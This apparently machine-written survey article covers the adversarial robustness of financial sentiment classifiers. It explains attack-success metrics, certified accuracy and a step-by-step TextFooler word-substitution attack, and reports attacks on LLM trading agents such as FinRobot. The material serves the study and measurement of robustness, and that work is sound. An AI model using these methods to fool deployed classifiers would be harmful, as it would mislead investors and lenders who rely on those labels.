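# Adversarial robustness of financial text classifiers and its relation to clean accuracy

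## Financial text classifiers and adversarial inputs

A financial text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of writing about money, such as a news sentence, a tweet, a company filing or a loan application. Investors, central banks and academic economists use these classifiers because there is far more financial text than people could read. Some of the people who write the text stand to gain from a particular label, and a small change of wording can sometimes change the classifier's output without changing a human reader's judgement. A classifier's adversarial robustness is its resistance to such deliberate changes.

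### The tasks

The most common task is sentence sentiment, in which the classifier labels a sentence from a news story as positive, negative or neutral. The labels refer to the likely effect on an investor, not the tone of the writing. In *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Takala and colleagues, 2013), "profit was 10 million" is neutral, while "profit increased dramatically from last year" is positive.

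A trading system also has to match each headline to a company. For example, it has to link "Apple cuts its sales forecast" to the ticker AAPL. A headline such as "Airbus wins order that Boeing had expected" is harder because it is good news for Airbus but bad news for Boeing.

Other classifiers predict market movements rather than a reader's judgement of the text. They use several days of tweets about a share, often together with past prices, to predict whether its price will go up or down on the next trading day. A run of complaints about late deliveries, for example, might lead to a prediction of "down". Credit-scoring classifiers estimate the risk of default from a loan applicant's own description, such as "I want to pay off two credit cards and have had the same employer for nine years", usually alongside figures such as income.

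### From word lists to prompted models

The oldest method counts the words in a text that appear on a negative list and a positive list, and labels the text by the balance. General-purpose lists do badly on financial text. Loughran and McDonald (2009), in *When is a Liability not a Liability?*, examined the annual reports (Form 10-K) that US companies filed from 1994 to 2008 and found that almost three-fourths of the words on the Harvard Dictionary's negative list are not usually negative in finance. They drew up their own lists, which became the standard ones. The 2014 version has 2,355 negative entries and 354 positive ones, according to the documentation of *data_dictionary_LoughranMcDonald* in the text-analysis package quanteda. A word list gives the same result every time and needs no training, but it ignores context. Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026), in *From dictionaries to AI*, point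 out that "the contraction is deepening" and "the contraction is easing" get the same score because they contain the same negative word.

BERT, a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018, processes a sentence as a whole. Developers train it in two stages. In pre-training, they mask 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of unlabelled text and adjust the network's weights so that it predicts the missing ones. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer and continue training on labelled sentences so that the network returns a probability for each label.

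Several teams have adapted BERT to finance, and at least three named their model FinBERT. Araci (2019) continued pre-training BERT on 46,143 Reuters documents and then fine-tuned it for sentiment. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020) used 4.9 billion tokens of company filings, earnings calls and analysts' reports, and trained some variants from scratch with a new vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) pre-trained theirs on about 16 billion words of general and financial text, using six prediction tasks of their own. The choice of model can affect robustness as well as clean accuracy. The vocabulary that Yang and colleagues built overlaps with BERT's by only 41 percent, so the same misspelt word can break into different tokens in the two models.

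Finance-tuned language models came later. FinGPT, an open-source project begun in 2023, fine-tunes larger general models on financial instructions and answers, so that the model generates the label as a word. A general model such as GPT-4 can instead be prompted with a plain-language description of the task, without extra training. Lopez-Lira and Tang had GPT-4 score headlines in this way, using only headlines from after its training data ended. This restriction is necessary because the training data may already contain what a share did after an older headline. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) reports that the scores predicted both the initial price reaction and the later drift, especially for smaller companies and for bad news.

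The European Central Bank recently used such tools on its own publication. In the May 2026 Financial Stability Review, Fell and colleagues applied a word list, a FinBERT and a prompted GPT model to all 43 issues of the Review from 2004 to 2025. The word list was a 391-term Federal Reserve list, not Loughran and McDonald's, and the FinBERT matches the description of Araci's. Correlations between the three sentiment series ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, and the ECB staff suggest using them to check the tone of successive drafts. Nobody has an obvious motive to trick a classifier that scores the bank's own prose, but outsiders write the material for another index in the same article. For that index, ECB staff ran GPT-4o mini over roughly 1.1 million *Financial Times* articles to look for events that could set off financial stress.

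### Test sets and clean accuracy

To compare classifiers, researchers run them on test sets, collections of texts whose correct labels they already have. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ texts $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

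The Financial PhraseBank, which Malo and colleagues made from English-language news on companies listed in Helsinki, is the usual test set for sentence sentiment. They took 10,000 articles at random, discarded every sentence without a term from their financial lexicon, and sampled about 5,000 of the remaining 53,400 sentences. Sixteen annotators, three of them researchers and the rest master's students at Aalto University's business school, labelled the sentences from an investor's viewpoint, using only what each sentence states. Five to eight of them judged each sentence, and the majority vote became the correct label.

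These votes were often split. On 150 sentences that all sixteen annotators labelled, the average pair agreed about 75 percent of the time. Pairs hardly ever disagreed over positive against negative (98.7 percent agreement), but for positive against neutral agreement was 75.2 percent, which Malo and colleagues put down to the difficulty of telling real good news from "commonly used company glitter". They therefore published four nested subsets: 4,840 sentences with a simple majority, 4,211 with more than 66 percent agreement, 3,448 with more than 75 percent, and 2,259 on which everyone agreed. (The copy that many researchers download, Hugging Face's *financial_phrasebank*, has five or six more sentences in each.)

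Clean accuracy on PhraseBank means little unless the subset is known. Araci reports 0.86 on all sentences and 0.97 on those where all annotators agreed on the label, for the same method. The label shares also matter. Because 59.4 percent of the full set is neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would score 0.59. Counting words from Loughran and McDonald's lists comes close to doing that, since on the unanimous subset it found only 16 percent of the negative sentences and 12.5 percent of the positive ones.

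| FinBERT | Financial text in pre-training | Clean accuracy on PhraseBank |
|---|---|---|
| Araci | Reuters news, 29 million words | 0.86 (all), 0.97 (unanimous) |
| Yang and colleagues | Filings, earnings calls, analysts' reports, 4.9 billion tokens | 0.872 (best variant) |
| Liu and colleagues | Web news, finance articles and online questions, 12.7 billion words | 0.91 (base), 0.94 (large) |

The ranking is rough because the teams split the data differently. The table also does not isolate the effect of financial pre-training. In Araci's comparison, ordinary BERT fine-tuned on the same sentences already reached 0.85 on the full set.

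Three other test sets appear repeatedly in work on attacks. Twitter Financial News Sentiment holds about 12,000 finance-related tweets labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. SEntFiN contains about 10,700 headlines and labels sentiment separately for each company or other entity in a headline, so it covers the Airbus and Boeing problem. The StockNet data, which Xu and Cohen released in 2018, pair tweets about 88 US-traded shares from 2014 and 2015 with price movements. Their model predicted the direction correctly in about 58 percent of cases, not far above chance. StockNet's labels record past price movements, so rewriting a tweet cannot change its correct label, even if a person might interpret the new version differently.

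### What makes an input adversarial

*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) uses a common definition from image research, in which an adversarial sample is an input changed very slightly to make a classifier err. In an image, the change can be too small to see. Readers can see most changes to a sentence, so the definition for text depends on meaning instead. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the classifier $f$ errs although the correct label has not changed. Formally, if $x$ has the correct label $y$ and $A(x)$ is the set of altered versions available to the attacker, an adversarial example is an $x'$ in $A(x)$ whose correct label is still $y$ but for which $f(x') \neq y$.

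In one PhraseBank sentence, labeled negative, the drug company Orion Corp "reported a fall in its third-quarter earnings" after spending more on research and marketing. If an attacker replaces "a fall" with "a drop", the news is just as bad for an investor, so the correct label is still negative. The new sentence is an adversarial example if a classifier labels the original correctly but labels this version neutral. If the attacker writes "a rise" instead, the news itself has changed, and a classifier that switches to positive is correct. "A dip" is a borderline case, because some readers would take it to mean a smaller decrease.

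A classifier's mistakes on text that nobody has tampered with lower its clean accuracy, but they do not count as adversarial examples. For instance, Araci's FinBERT wrongly labelled as negative a sentence in which a company's pre-tax loss had shrunk from 2.2 million euros to 0.3 million.

How easily an attacker finds such an $x'$ depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, such as "positive" for their own company. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the classifier's internals, including its weights, and can calculate which words most affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can at most submit texts and observe the outputs. An attacker who cannot submit texts may build the altered text against a substitute model and hope that it also works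 on the real one. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists this approach among the threats to proprietary financial systems. In finance, the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is not always clear, because Loughran and McDonald's lists and the weights of several FinBERTs are public. If a fund runs one of these unchanged, anyone who guesses which one has white-box access.

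### Who could gain, and what they can change

Zeng and colleagues observe that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels. The clearest case is a company, which writes its own filings and press releases, profits from a favourable reading, and may choose its words freely as long as it does not mislead investors about anything material.

There is good evidence that companies write with programs in mind. Automated downloads of US annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used such downloads to estimate how much of a company's audience consists of machines. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the filing was 0.24 standard deviations easier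 for software to process. Downloads by other readers showed no such link. Their main test compares filings before and after Loughran and McDonald's word lists appeared in a journal in 2011. After that, companies with many machine readers began to avoid words on the new negative list but not those on the older Harvard list.

A general shift toward positive language does not easily explain that contrast, because it would have reduced the use of the Harvard words too. In the 2023 journal version, Cao and colleagues add the release of BERT in 2018 as a second such event, and find a stronger effect in companies that need outside finance or face a lower risk of being sued. But a reworded filing is an adversarial example only if the rewording changes the classifier's label without changing a competent reader's judgement. These findings about word choice do not establish either condition.

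Other writers have less control over the text. A social media user who owns a stock, or has bet against it, can word and repeat their own posts freely but cannot change anyone else's. A borrower controls a few sentences of one application and may get only one try, though the reward, a loan or a lower interest rate, is immediate. Someone who breaks into a news feed can alter text that other people wrote and that readers trust. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) examines a similar intruder who alters prices instead of words, adding small disturbances to the live market data that a trading program receives, in both white-box and black-box settings.

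On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 1 percent within minutes and recovered soon after the agency and the White House denied the report. The tweet was not an adversarial example, although the episode often comes up in discussions of attacks on trading programs. Its content was false, and people and software both reacted to it, but a classifier that labelled it as very bad news would have labelled it correctly.

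*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports that, in tests, a trading agent running on a language model often traded on invented events, such as the overnight arrest of a chief executive. It concludes that no filter that examines only the content can separate such stories from real news, because the marks of credibility that make them effective also appear in real news. It recommends verifying where a story came from and limiting the size of the trades that follow, neither of which requires changing how the classifier labels text.

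## The scores reported alongside accuracy

To measure robustness, researchers run a classifier on the original texts in a test set and on versions that an attacker has altered, then compare the labels. This comparison yields several scores, but published work does not name them consistently. The same test can therefore appear as a 32, 40 or 52 percent success for the attacker, depending on which score the name refers to.

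### One attack on 100 headlines

Suppose a classifier labels 100 headlines as positive, neutral or negative and gets 80 right. An attacker then tries to alter each headline so that the classifier's label changes while the headline's meaning for an investor stays the same. The classifier now gets 32 of those 80 wrong. Of the 20 headlines it originally got wrong, 6 switch to the other wrong label and none becomes right.

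Let $n$ be the number of headlines (100), $c$ the number that the classifier labels correctly before the attack (80), $s$ the number of these that the attack turns wrong (32), and $u$ the number of other headlines whose label changes (6). The usual scores are then:

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | $c/n$ | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack | $(c-s)/n$ | 48% |
| Attack success rate (ASR), correctly labelled inputs | $s/c$ | 40% |
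| ASR, all inputs | $s/n$ | 32% |
| Flip rate | $(s+u)/n$ | 38% |
| Absolute drop | clean accuracy − accuracy under attack | 32 points |
| Relative drop | absolute drop / clean accuracy | 40% |

The flip rate is the only one of these scores that researchers can calculate without the correct labels, so it is useful for unlabeled live news. But it also counts the six headlines that changed from one wrong label to another.

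Researchers can calculate a relative drop for scores other than accuracy. Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, do this for filters that look for fraudulent text messages. Their score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged messages that really are malicious) with recall $R$ (the share of malicious messages that the filter flags):

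$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{RDR} = \frac{F1_{\text{clean}} - F1_{\text{attacked}}}{F1_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The second quantity, the Robustness Degradation Ratio, divides by the clean score because the same attacked F1 can reflect a small or a large relative fall. An attacked F1 of 0.60 is an 8 percent fall for a filter that started at 0.65 and a 37 percent fall for one that started at 0.95.

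### What the attack success rate is a percentage of

The 40 percent in the table is the share of correct labels that the attacker can break. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), an early paper on attacks by word replacement, measured success in the same way, attacking only examples that the model had classified correctly. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that process sound and video, also defines attack success rate (ASR) this way and explains that counting the model's ordinary errors would inflate it.

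Other definitions give different results for the same 100 headlines. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines ASR as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, which is 32 here. *LimeAttack* (2023) divides the number of inputs that are wrong after the attack by the total number of inputs, which gives 52 percent because the 20 headlines the classifier got wrong before the attack also count as successes.

The choice of ASR formula also affects any score derived from the ASR. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the ASR. With *LimeAttack*'s formula, this gives 48, the true accuracy under attack, but if the ASR covers only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, the result is 60, which is 12 points too high.

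The attack success rate (ASR) of ChameleonAttack, a method that adds machine-generated text to a model's input, depends on the base used to calculate it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the method on FinRobot, an AI agent for equity research, in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*. When FinRobot ran on the language model Qwen3-8B, its accuracy fell from 89.4 to 36.2 percent. They report an ASR of 53.2 percent, which is the absolute drop in accuracy. If no wrong answer became right, the ASR on correctly labelled inputs was 53.2/89.4, or about 59.5 percent.

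Changing the base does more than raise the number, as the results for FinRobot on three language models show. The last column is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

| Language model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR as reported | ASR on correctly labelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
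| Falcon-7B | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

The Falcon version had the lowest reported ASR of the three, but it started with far fewer correct answers and lost two-thirds of them, the largest share. The ranking reverses in the same way for the other two agents that Liu, Li and colleagues tested. For FinBERT and three other stand-alone models, they list ASRs of up to 93.4 percent but not the clean accuracies, so a reader cannot convert the ASRs to shares of correct answers lost or calculate the accuracy under attack.

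### Why accuracy under attack follows clean accuracy

The scores in the first table are linked. Multiplying and dividing accuracy under attack by $c$ gives

$$\frac{c-s}{n} = \frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{c-s}{c} = \frac{c}{n}\left(1-\frac{s}{c}\right),$$

or, in words,

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR on correctly labelled inputs}).$$

For the 100 headlines, this is 0.80 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.48.

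The identity holds only if every input that the classifier mislabels before the attack also counts as a failure under attack. This rule makes sense because an attacker can leave an already mislabelled headline alone. Attack programs usually apply the rule by skipping such inputs. If researchers instead alter and score all the texts, an alteration can accidentally correct a mistake. Had 2 of the 20 wrong headlines become right, accuracy under attack would have been 50 percent, and the identity would have failed. It can also fail when the two accuracies come from different texts. *GenFighter* (2024), which tests a defence against altered text, takes clean accuracy from the whole test set but scores under attack from 1,000 random samples.

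Since the ASR cannot be negative, accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy when the rule holds. The two scores are therefore partly correlated by construction. For example, if three classifiers have clean accuracies of 60, 75 and 90 percent, and an attack breaks 40 percent of each one's correct labels, their accuracies under attack are 36, 45 and 54 percent. The two scores are perfectly correlated in this example, even though the classifiers are equally easy to fool.

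The absolute drop has the opposite bias. In the same example, the drops are 24, 30 and 36 points, so the classifier with the highest clean accuracy appears the least robust. A test of whether clean accuracy predicts resistance to attack should therefore compare it with the ASR on correctly labelled inputs or with the relative drop, which are the same number when the score is accuracy.

Even that comparison is not quite fair, because each classifier's ASR covers only the headlines it originally labels correctly, and these differ between classifiers. The stronger classifier's ASR may include borderline headlines that the weaker one gets wrong, and attacks are probably more likely to succeed on those. Researchers can avoid the problem by also reporting the ASR on the headlines that both classifiers label correctly before the attack.

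### The attacker's effort

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the classifier and the attack. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (2022) tested a film-review classifier with 80 percent clean accuracy against seven attacks. Its accuracy fell to 44 percent under the weakest attack and 0 percent under the two strongest. Liu, Li and colleagues found an even wider range for a FinBERT on the Financial PhraseBank. ChameleonAttack had an ASR of 92.5 percent, but TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, had an ASR of 7.0 percent, so a test with TextFooler alone might have made the model seem robust.

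Attack success rates (ASR) differ partly because attacks permit different changes. *TextAttack* (2020), a software package that reproduces 16 published attacks, describes each by four components: the attacker's goal, the constraints on the altered text, the kind of change, and the method of searching for a successful change. An attack that may append a sentence has options that a synonym attack lacks, so a higher ASR does not mean that its search method is better.

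Effort is the other part. The most common measure of how much an attack changes is the perturbation rate,

$$\text{perturbation rate} = \frac{\text{words changed}}{\text{words in the text}}.$$

Replacing two words in a ten-word headline is a replacement rate of 20 percent. An ASR of 40 percent is a weaker result for the attacker at that rate than at 10 percent, because a reader is more likely to notice the changes or find that the meaning has shifted.

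The number of queries measures how much searching an attack does. Each query submits one text to the classifier to see its output. Attacks with similar ASRs can need very different numbers of queries. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) presents an attack that needs at least a third fewer queries than TextFooler and loses less than 2 percent in success rate, while two older attacks need at least 20 and 50 times as many queries as the new one. An average over successful attacks alone is too low, because a program typically uses the most queries on the texts where it fails.

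The query count matters less to a company that can test its press release on a downloaded copy of FinBERT than to a borrower who submits a single loan application and so gets only one query.

Researchers also choose a search budget, the largest number of queries or candidate texts that the attacker may try. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* notes that a lower query budget gives a higher accuracy under attack, and that text classification had no established protocol for setting it. Its own tests put no limit on queries. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) measured the effect of a budget on Araci's FinBERT. They generated up to 40 paraphrases per sentence for PhraseBank sentences that the model labelled correctly. Using the same classifier, sentences and paraphrasing method throughout, they found that the search could change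 the label of about 11 percent of the sentences with 4 randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence, about 31 percent with 25, and about 39 percent with all of them.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity to test conditions in tabular fraud and credit data. In *FraudBench*, the test protocol changed both their conclusions about robustness and their ranking of models.

### Tested and certified accuracy

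If an attack finds a version of a headline that fools the classifier, that settles the matter for that headline. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed. The quantity that a cautious user wants is worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly in every permitted version:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i \text{ for all } x' \in A(x_i)\right],$$

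where $A(x_i)$ is again the set of altered versions available to the attacker, here including the unaltered text.

Accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. In the example, it is at most 48 percent and could be much lower. Researchers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a headline as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

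Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of inputs for which a proof establishes that no change in a stated set alters the correct label. For a small set, a program can produce the proof by trying everything. If four words in a headline each have three permitted synonyms, there are $4^4 = 256$ versions including the original, and testing them all is easy. With ten such words there are more than a million, so methods for larger sets calculate limits on the classifier's output over the whole set instead of testing each version. The scores then stand in a fixed order:

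$$\text{certified} \le \text{worst-case} \le \text{under one attack} \le \text{clean}.$$

A certificate for synonym replacement gives no protection against an appended sentence, because that change is outside the stated set.

Certifying a classifier against free paraphrasing is much harder, since nobody can list all paraphrases of a sentence. To work out what a guarantee would require, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measure closeness in meaning with a second language model and consider all paraphrases within a fixed distance of the original. They approximate the classifier by a linear function near the original sentence and prove that, under this approximation, if a search finds no successful attack and its paraphrases cover the whole region densely enough, the classifier is robust within a slightly smaller distance. But the number of paraphrases needed grows exponentially with the number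 of directions in which the sentence can vary.

Their FinBERT test did not come close to meeting this condition. Along the direction that most affects the label, the largest gap between neighbouring paraphrases typically spanned at least 83 percent of the permitted distance. The roughly 61 percent of sentences that survived the search therefore have no guarantee of robustness. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also calculated upper bounds on the share of sentences whose labels an attacker could flip. These bounds reached 100 percent at a distance of about 0.2, while the nearest usable paraphrases lay at about 0.25, so they provide no guarantee for real paraphrases.

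### Which wrong label the attack produces

All the scores so far count every wrong label equally, although different errors can have different consequences for an investor. Suppose a fund buys on positive news, sells on negative news and otherwise does nothing. If an attack turns a positive headline neutral, the fund misses a purchase, but if the attack turns it negative, the fund sells a share it should have bought.

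A table of which class turns into which separates these cases. For the 80 headlines that the classifier first labelled correctly, it might look like this:

| Correct label | Positive after attack | Neutral after attack | Negative after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (20) | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Neutral (52) | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| Negative (8) | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Of the 32 successful attacks, 29 moved the label by one step and only 3 reversed it between positive and negative. Researchers can express this as a single number by coding the ordered labels as −1, 0 and 1 and calculating the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct codes. Here it is (29 × 1 + 3 × 2)/80, or about 0.44. An attack with the same ASR but 10 reversals would have a mean absolute error of about 0.53.

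The coding makes a reversal exactly twice as bad as a one-step error, which may be too little. A user who knows the costs can set them directly. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, does so for credit decisions with two outcomes, multiplying the number of false alarms and the number of missed defaults by separate costs and adding the results. With three labels the formula becomes

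$$\text{cost} = \sum_{j \neq k} w_{jk}\, n_{jk},$$

where $n_{jk}$ is the number of texts with correct label $j$ that receive label $k$, and $w_{jk}$ is the cost of that error. If a reversal costs 5 and any other error costs 1, the attack in the table costs 44 and the one with 10 reversals costs 72, at the same ASR.

The table also shows the effect of unequal class sizes. Suppose 60 of the 100 headlines are neutral, 28 positive and 12 negative, roughly the proportions in the Financial PhraseBank. Under attack, the classifier still labels 38 of the 60 neutral headlines correctly (63 percent), but only 2 of the 12 negative ones (17 percent). Its overall accuracy of 48 percent mostly reflects the neutral headlines. When each class counts equally, the attack reduces average accuracy from 75 percent to 36 percent.

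The program that always answers "neutral" is the extreme case, with an ASR of zero. Under any attack it would keep its 59 percent accuracy on the full PhraseBank and outscore a useful classifier that an attacker had reduced to 48 percent. Fraud data are even more imbalanced. Only 356 of the 27,037 messages that Chiuseni and colleagues used were malicious, so a filter that let every message through would be almost 99 percent accurate, with or without an attack. Its recall would be zero, so F1 is a better choice there.

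### Confidence and money

An attack can do damage without changing a label. If the classifier's probability for the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the label usually stays the same and the attack does not count toward the attack success rate. A fund that buys in proportion to the classifier's confidence would buy much less.

The simplest measure is the average change in the probability of the correct label. Baviskar also uses two standard measures of whether probabilities deserve trust. For a yes-or-no outcome $y_i$ (1 or 0) and a predicted probability $p_i$, the Brier score is

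$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. The fall from 0.95 to 0.55 raises the contribution of a correct "yes" from 0.0025 to 0.2025. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group. If a classifier is right only 60 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident, that group has a gap of 0.30.

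Lenders turn probabilities into prices. The expected loss on a loan is

$$EL = PD \times LGD \times EAD,$$

where $PD$ is the probability of default, $LGD$ the share of the money that the lender loses in a default, and $EAD$ the amount outstanding at that time. Take a one-year loan of 10,000 euros with a loss share of 60 percent. If a reworded application lowers the estimated default probability from 8 to 5 percent, the expected loss falls from 480 to 300 euros. A lender that adds expected loss to the interest rate would then charge 1.8 percentage points less, although it would have approved the loan either way.

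For a whole portfolio, risk managers also examine rare bad outcomes. Value-at-risk at the 95 percent level is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 95 percent chance of staying within, and expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. When Baviskar attacked a model of tabular credit data by slightly changing the data, expected loss rose by about 5 percent. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, fell by roughly 10.6 percent. The percentage fall in a statistical score therefore does not directly give the percentage rise in financial loss.

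For trading systems the usual measures come from the portfolio's daily returns $r_1, \dots, r_T$. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), which studies attacks on groups of trading agents, uses returns after trading costs and 252 trading days a year:

$$CR = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+r_t) - 1, \qquad AR = (1+CR)^{252/T} - 1,$$

$$AV = \sqrt{252}\,\text{sd}(r_t), \qquad SR = \frac{\sqrt{252}\,\text{mean}(r_t)}{\text{sd}(r_t)}.$$

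$CR$ is the cumulative return, $AR$ is the same return as a yearly rate, $AV$ is the annual volatility, and $SR$ is the Sharpe ratio, which relates return to volatility. The effect of an attack on each score is the score with the attack minus the score without it.

These differences can be large even when the attacker changes very little. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), an attacker altered headlines on a single day of a 14-month simulation, and the annual return fell by up to 17.7 percentage points. Compounding helps explain how one day can matter so much. If a portfolio would have gained 20 percent over a year, but a false label turns one day's 5 percent gain into a 5 percent loss, the yearly return drops to about 8.6 percent. The same false label on a day when prices hardly moved would barely change the return. A portfolio result depends on the market as well as on the classifier,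 and the 17.7-point drop is the most damaging case.

Simulated returns also depend on trading costs. *FinDPO* (2025) compared portfolios that follow different sentiment classifiers and found that without trading costs all of them performed relatively well, even those using word lists. The FinBERT portfolio had a cumulative return of 199 percent, compared with 83 percent for the S&P 500. A simulation without trading costs therefore overstates how profitable a portfolio was before the attack, and omits the cost of any extra trades the attack causes.

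### How certain the scores are

Many tests on financial text use a few hundred sentences or fewer, because attacks are slow and checking the altered texts takes human time. For a share $p$ measured on $m$ texts, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

The 48 percent accuracy under attack, measured on 100 headlines, has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 38 to 58 percent. The ASR of 40 percent was measured on only 80 headlines, and its interval is 29 to 51 percent. If a second attack had an ASR of 45 percent on a similar sample, that would not show it was stronger. With 1,000 headlines, the margin for accuracy under attack shrinks from about 10 points to about 3.

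For scores without such a simple formula, such as F1 or expected loss, researchers can use the bootstrap, as Baviskar does. They draw many new samples of the same size from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculate the score on each, and take the range of the middle 95 percent of results as the interval. When two classifiers are tested on the same headlines, each new sample should include both sets of predictions, so that the interval can be calculated for the difference between the two scores.

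Published margins of error are often wide or missing. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari estimate the share of vulnerable sentences from a sample of 190, with a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Chiuseni and colleagues tested on only about 71 malicious messages, so one message shifts recall by 1.4 points, and they leave confidence intervals to future work. Rare classes have the widest margins. With 2 of 12 negative headlines surviving the attack, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true survival rate runs from about 2 to 48 percent.

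## Word substitution attacks

A word substitution attack replaces a few words in a text with words of similar meaning until the classifier's label changes. Financial writing offers many chances for this, because "fall", "drop", "decline" and "decrease" mean the same thing to an investor reading about earnings. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that later studies in this area most often use for comparison. TextFooler is a black-box attack, but the attacker must see the probability of each label, not just the label itself.

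### How TextFooler works

TextFooler first looks for the words that matter most to the classifier. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If $F_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label $y$ for the text $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the importance of that word is

$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

If the deletion alone changes the label to some other label $y'$, TextFooler adds the rise in the probability of $y'$:

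$$I_i = \left[F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})\right] + \left[F_{y'}(x_{\setminus i}) - F_{y'}(x)\right].$$

It then sorts the words by importance and drops function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing those would wreck the grammar.

The program starts with the most important word and looks for replacements in an embedding space, where words with similar uses lie close together. Ordinary embeddings put "rise" and "fall" near each other because they occur in the same contexts, so Jin and colleagues use a version adjusted to bring synonyms together. They take up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original word (a measure of closeness with a maximum of 1) is above 0.7.

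The candidates then pass through two filters. The first keeps only those with the same part of speech as the original word. The second puts each candidate into the sentence, converts the old and new sentences into vectors with a separate neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discards the candidate if the vectors are too far apart.

TextFooler submits the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them change the label, it picks the one among those that is closest in meaning to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace or uses up its query budget, if the researchers have set one.

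### A worked example

Take the invented sentence "Quarterly profit declined sharply as material costs climbed", and suppose that a classifier gives it probabilities of 0.91 for negative, 0.06 for neutral and 0.03 for positive. All the numbers in this example are invented too. Deleting the words one at a time gives these results:

| Deleted word | Negative | Neutral | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
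| declined | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| climbed | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| sharply | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| costs | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| profit | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Removing "declined" changes the label to neutral, so the word's importance is (0.91 − 0.38) + (0.45 − 0.06) = 0.92. The other words score lower.

TextFooler therefore starts with "declined". Suppose the candidate replacements from the embedding are "reduction", "refused", "decreased" and "dwindled". The part-of-speech filter removes "reduction" because it is a noun, and the sentence filter removes "refused" because it means "declined" in the sense of declining an offer. The probability of negative is 0.88 with "decreased" and 0.58 with "dwindled". Neither word changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "dwindled", which gives the lower probability, and goes on to "climbed".

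| Replacement for "climbed" | Negative | Neutral | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| mounted | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| ascended | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Both "mounted" and "ascended" change the label to neutral. "Ascended" affects the prediction more, but TextFooler picks "mounted" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The result is "Quarterly profit dwindled sharply as material costs mounted", which an investor would still consider bad news. The attack changed two of eight words, a perturbation rate of 25 percent, and used 14 queries: one for the original sentence, eight for the deletions and five for the candidates that passed both filters.

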